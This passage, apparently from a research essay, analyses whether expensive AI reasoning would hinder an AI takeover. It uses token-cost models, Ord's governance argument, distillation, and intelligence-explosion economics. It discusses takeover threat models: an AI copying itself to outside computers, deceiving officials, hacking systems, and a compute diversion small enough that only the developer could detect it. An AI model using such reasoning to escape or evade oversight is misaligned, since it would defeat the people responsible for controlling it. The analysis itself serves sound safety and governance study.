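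AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, the average number of tokens per success would rise from 40 million to 167 million. Someone who can retry freely would prefer the small budget if the retries are independent, but someone with one chance would choose the large one.

Better models can reduce the need for large token budgets. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of short security exercises with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest takes a person 12 hours.

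The simulated network has no active defenders, and actions that would trigger an alarm carry no penalty. The results therefore show how spending affects progress through a long series of dependent steps, but not how much more an agent would have to spend if people were responding to it.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent can turn routine steps into hard ones, each of which costs an extra 995,000 tokens in the example. An opponent's response can also require a new decision, which may provoke another response. If every hard decision leads to a further one with probability r, the original 20 become on average

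20 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the plan has 40 hard decisions and takes about 45 million tokens. At r = 0.9, it has 200 and takes about 205 million. If each decision leads to at least one more on average, the number of hard decisions keeps growing until one side gives up or runs out of resources. A plan therefore has a low cost only if it provokes few responses or succeeds before many of them arrive.

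Anyone trying to stop a dangerous AI would also have to spend money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on attack and defence exercises at fixed levels of spending, counting the cost of data lookups as well as reasoning. Performance on the attack exercises improved with more computation, but performance on the defence exercises followed a different pattern. Extra spending that helps one side may therefore not help the other in the same way.

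How much the AI can reason also depends on how quickly its opponents respond. If people need a week to organise a response, one copy writing 50 tokens a second can produce 30 million tokens in the meantime, enough for 30 hard decisions at a million tokens each. It can think at length after each response and carry out the steps in between with little reasoning. If the opponent is another AI system that responds within seconds, there may be no time for a million tokens of reasoning, which would take a single copy more than five hours.

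## Would fewer, costlier AI workers make an AI takeover less likely?

Costly reasoning would make a takeover harder if the takeover required a very large AI workforce. It would protect much less against a plan that a few copies of a model could carry out, or against a developer that uses expensive reasoning to train a cheaper and better model. Nobody has tested this directly, so the evidence comes from economic models and experiments with AI research agents.

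### The optimistic argument

Most of the argument comes from Ord's writing on AI governance. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, discusses how costly inference would change the arrival of human-level AI. Applied to a takeover, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems that can do a person's job are expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than the person.
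2. Their developer can therefore run only a small number of them at first.
3. Running many more takes money and chips on a scale that other people notice.
4. Governments and researchers gain time to study the systems and respond before the systems have much influence.

If a model's ability comes from training alone, Ord expects it to cost much less than human labour from the start. Its developer could then spend the profits on chips, run more copies and earn more. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the running cost by up to ten times, which would slow this growth. In the meantime, policymakers could see demonstrations and safety researchers could examine the systems.

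The extra computation could also make each copy slower. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A hundredfold increase in computation per task could slow them to between 0.1 and 1 times human speed, so people would have more time to react to a plan already under way.

### Costly reasoning that trains the next model

The argument depends on whether developers use the extra inference at deployment or during training. At deployment, a model has to repeat the long reasoning for every new request. During training, a developer has a model reason at length, keeps the best results and trains a new model on them. The new model may then reach the same answers with much less reasoning, so the developer could run many copies of it.

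A developer could repeat this cycle many times, a process called iterated distillation and amplification. Google DeepMind used it for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. Two copies then played 25,000 games using a search that called the network thousands of times. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then repeated the process with the improved network.

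After 40 days and 29 million games, the ratings that Ord reports were:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| World's best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat a world champion | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone played at a professional level without the thousands of extra calls. If the same process worked for language models, the developer would pay for the long reasoning once and could then run many cheap copies. But search added more than 2,100 points, so the strongest version remained expensive to run.

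Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to recognise better play. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer was known to have used the full cycle successfully on language models. He thought the cycle might stall early, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Some later results are consistent with its use. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 outscored Opus 4.5 at a lower cost per task, but outsiders can't tell whether that gain came from long reasoning during training.

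Using inference in training would also make progress harder to see, because a company could substantially improve its best model without releasing it to the public. Ord notes that this computation counts towards the training threshold in the EU's AI Act, but that the threshold triggers oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. He therefore recommends that governments require companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

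### How long a high launch cost lasts

The time that people gain depends on how far above human wages the first systems start and how fast their cost falls:

years until AI and human costs are equal = log(AI's launch cost / human cost) / log(yearly fall in cost)

If the first system costs ten times as much as a person and its cost falls 13-fold a year, it matches the person's cost after 11 months. This takes 17 months if the cost falls fivefold a year, and four and a half years if it falls 40% a year. Starting at a hundred times the human cost would double each time.

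AI can become better than people at an important task and cost less from the start, so some work may have no expensive period at all. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental AI research. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at a lower total cost, with chip time priced at $2.50 an hour and human work at $119 an hour. A person never became better value within the budgets tested. However, the human results varied widely, and a system that could do all of a researcher's work might cost far more than Opus 5.5.

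### Who can pay, and who can see the spending

Ord's account of the hardware suggests that heavy spending on inference would be hard to notice. Training works best with the chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many data centres. He expects this to make it harder for governments to keep track of leading models, and to weaken export controls and rules that require chip owners to know their customers.

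A developer that runs a model on its own chips also doesn't receive a bill that an outsider might see. A thousand AI workers would use about 2.7 billion tokens a day, or 0.014% of the output that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's fleet. Outsiders can see a company build new data centres, but only the company could spot such a small diversion, and only if it closely monitored how its chips were used.

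Laws that identify dangerous models by their training computation have a similar gap. In his earlier essay, Ord suggests counting each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference, the equivalent exponent is

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

A small model that could use 10,000 times more test-time compute would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, far above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Not every small model could do this, because many methods of using extra compute stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase.

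High running costs also determine who gets the best systems. Customers with more money can buy better answers, and a developer can use all its AI workers itself before selling access to any. It would probably concentrate their expensive reasoning on the most valuable tasks first, such as AI research or cyber operations. If only a few organisations own the best systems, a government can supervise them more easily, but an AI system trying to gain control would also have fewer organisations to deceive.

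The concentration may not last. Ord argues that higher running costs weaken economies of scale, which could leave more room for small companies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly predicts that the price of a research run of a given quality will fall every year, so more organisations will be able to afford one. Supervising a few large developers would then cover a shrinking share of the systems that could do dangerous work.

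### AI research with a small workforce

AI research may be the most important use of scarce AI workers, because its results could end the scarcity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. If this loop is possible, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly even with a fixed stock of chips.

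In standard growth models, enough ordinary researchers can always replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would let some number of first-year computer science students do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates two things:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
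- Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. With a fixed fleet, it determines the size of the AI workforce.

Research output R depends on capability α, the AI workforce X and the number of human researchers L:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes the tasks that AI can't do a bottleneck. The formula applies when AI workers are plentiful enough for people to leave them all the tasks they can do. For a developer with 1,000 human researchers, it gives the following output, measured in human researchers:

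| AI workers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 68,000 |
| 1 million | 5,800 | 207,000 |
| unlimited | 5,900 | 367,000 |

Cutting the AI workforce from a million to 10,000 reduces research output by 26% if AI can do half the tasks, and by 95% if it can do 90% of them. The cost of reasoning therefore matters much more once AI can do most of the work. Before that, the tasks left to people limit research however many AI workers there are.

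For progress to keep accelerating with the same chips and staff, capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli compares each with the past growth in research staff. For efficiency this gives

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are in natural logarithms, so efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. A value above 1 means each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is just enough to keep progress accelerating. The corresponding figure for capability, 3.45, comes from the growth of METR's time horizons and an estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do.

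Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy historical data. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the combinations, which is a more robust result. An explosion therefore probably depends more on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance than on how fast it learns new tasks.

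This is some of the best support for the optimistic argument, since slow progress in reducing the cost of reasoning could prevent the explosion. But the efficiency rate is the weakest input. Tadepalli pooled four estimates that ranged from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Each used alone, they would give efficiency returns from 0.1 to 1.4. The highest estimate is Gundlach and colleagues' roughly threefold yearly gain on GPQA Diamond, which applied only to models that improved on earlier ones.

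Tadepalli also assigns the same efficiency to every automated task, which leaves out the high launch cost that Ord describes. If newly automated tasks need far more computation per human-hour, the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the model implies. The model doesn't cover full automation of research, and it treats superhuman judgement only as higher efficiency.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are somewhat more sceptical. They allow for the possibility that AI gets better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. They conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

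Tadepalli leaves out expensive experiments. If research requires them, the number of AI workers and the cost of their reasoning may not be the main limits. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day automated research campaign in which chips cost $10,800 and the agents' inference cost $1,074. A tenfold rise in the price of inference would have increased the total by 81%. The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish.

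### Dividing research among millions of workers

Even a very large AI workforce might not speed up research much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that making the same discovery twice is worth little more than making it once. More researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

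Trammell therefore treats useful research effort as the smaller of two quantities: the labour available, and the labour that existing methods can divide and coordinate. He calls those methods parallelization technology and describes three possible outcomes after AI research is fully automated, assuming that the other conditions for an explosion hold:

- If the methods improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion happens as in standard models.
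- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, research may move to a higher growth rate without accelerating indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't estimate which is most likely. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. He expects this to allow a large but limited one-time jump in the number that can work together.

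A limit on how many AI workers research can use at once would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also make the number of available workers less important. Suppose a research programme can use at most 100,000. If costly reasoning cuts the available workforce from 10 million to 1 million, the programme doesn't slow down. It slows down only if the workforce falls below 100,000.

Experiments with current agents show both duplicated work and ways to reduce it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that implemented the same two features within 13 minutes, although they shared notes and one had announced what it was working on. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. On one of these, the four agents scored 21% higher than a single agent, but their score improved by only 1.2% in the second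 half of the budget. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared experience produced programs that took 2% to 28% less time to run than those written by agents working independently.

One continuous run can also work better on long tasks than several shorter ones. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this on optimising AI software, comparing one long run with two or four shorter runs that together used the same amount of chip time. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems.

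Much larger groups can still produce results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group of agents behind OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, had about ten thousand members working at once. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried a single agent, so we can't tell how much the group's size helped. In Anthropic's tests of teams of up to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing returns.

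Agents also need to use their resources well. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each trained a model, and the agents that used more chip time didn't get higher ratings from people for their models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours of chip time, and people preferred its model to the models of two agents that each used about 1,000 hours. Ten agents are too few to rule out a modest benefit from more chip time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents each left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One stopped seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

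### Plans that need many AI workers and plans that need few

Better AI workers can make up for there being fewer of them. Trammell expects AI systems to get better at judging what to research, and eventually to think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. At present, copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr. A developer that could afford only a few hundred AI workers might therefore gain more from improving or diversifying them than from adding thousands of identical copies.

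The number of AI workers matters most for a takeover that requires a huge amount of routine work, such as replacing most human workers or policing a large population. A hundredfold rise in tokens per human-hour would cut Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's AI workers from 7 million to 70,000, far too few for either task. It would also slow a developer that wanted to buy more chips with its first AI workers' earnings. But 70,000 would be about seven times the combined staff of the leading AI developers, so a large workforce could still do the AI research tasks that AI can do.

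Other plans might need only a few very capable copies, for example to break into an important computer system or deceive a handful of officials. These plans depend on whether any copy is capable enough and whether someone can pay for its reasoning.

In February 2025 Ord argued that costly inference would make stolen weights (a model's parameters) less valuable, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model. The GovAI report adds an exception for someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. That person could afford a lot of reasoning on each task, which would make more models capable enough to help. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers would face the same costs, so it would struggle to support a large workforce there but might be able to pay for a few copies.

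A shortage of AI workers would also hinder people trying to prevent a takeover. Safety research and cyber defence would compete with paying customers for the same expensive systems. An attacker may need to find only one weakness, while defenders may have to check millions of programs. Checking them would take 10,000 AI workers a hundred times as long as it would take a million.
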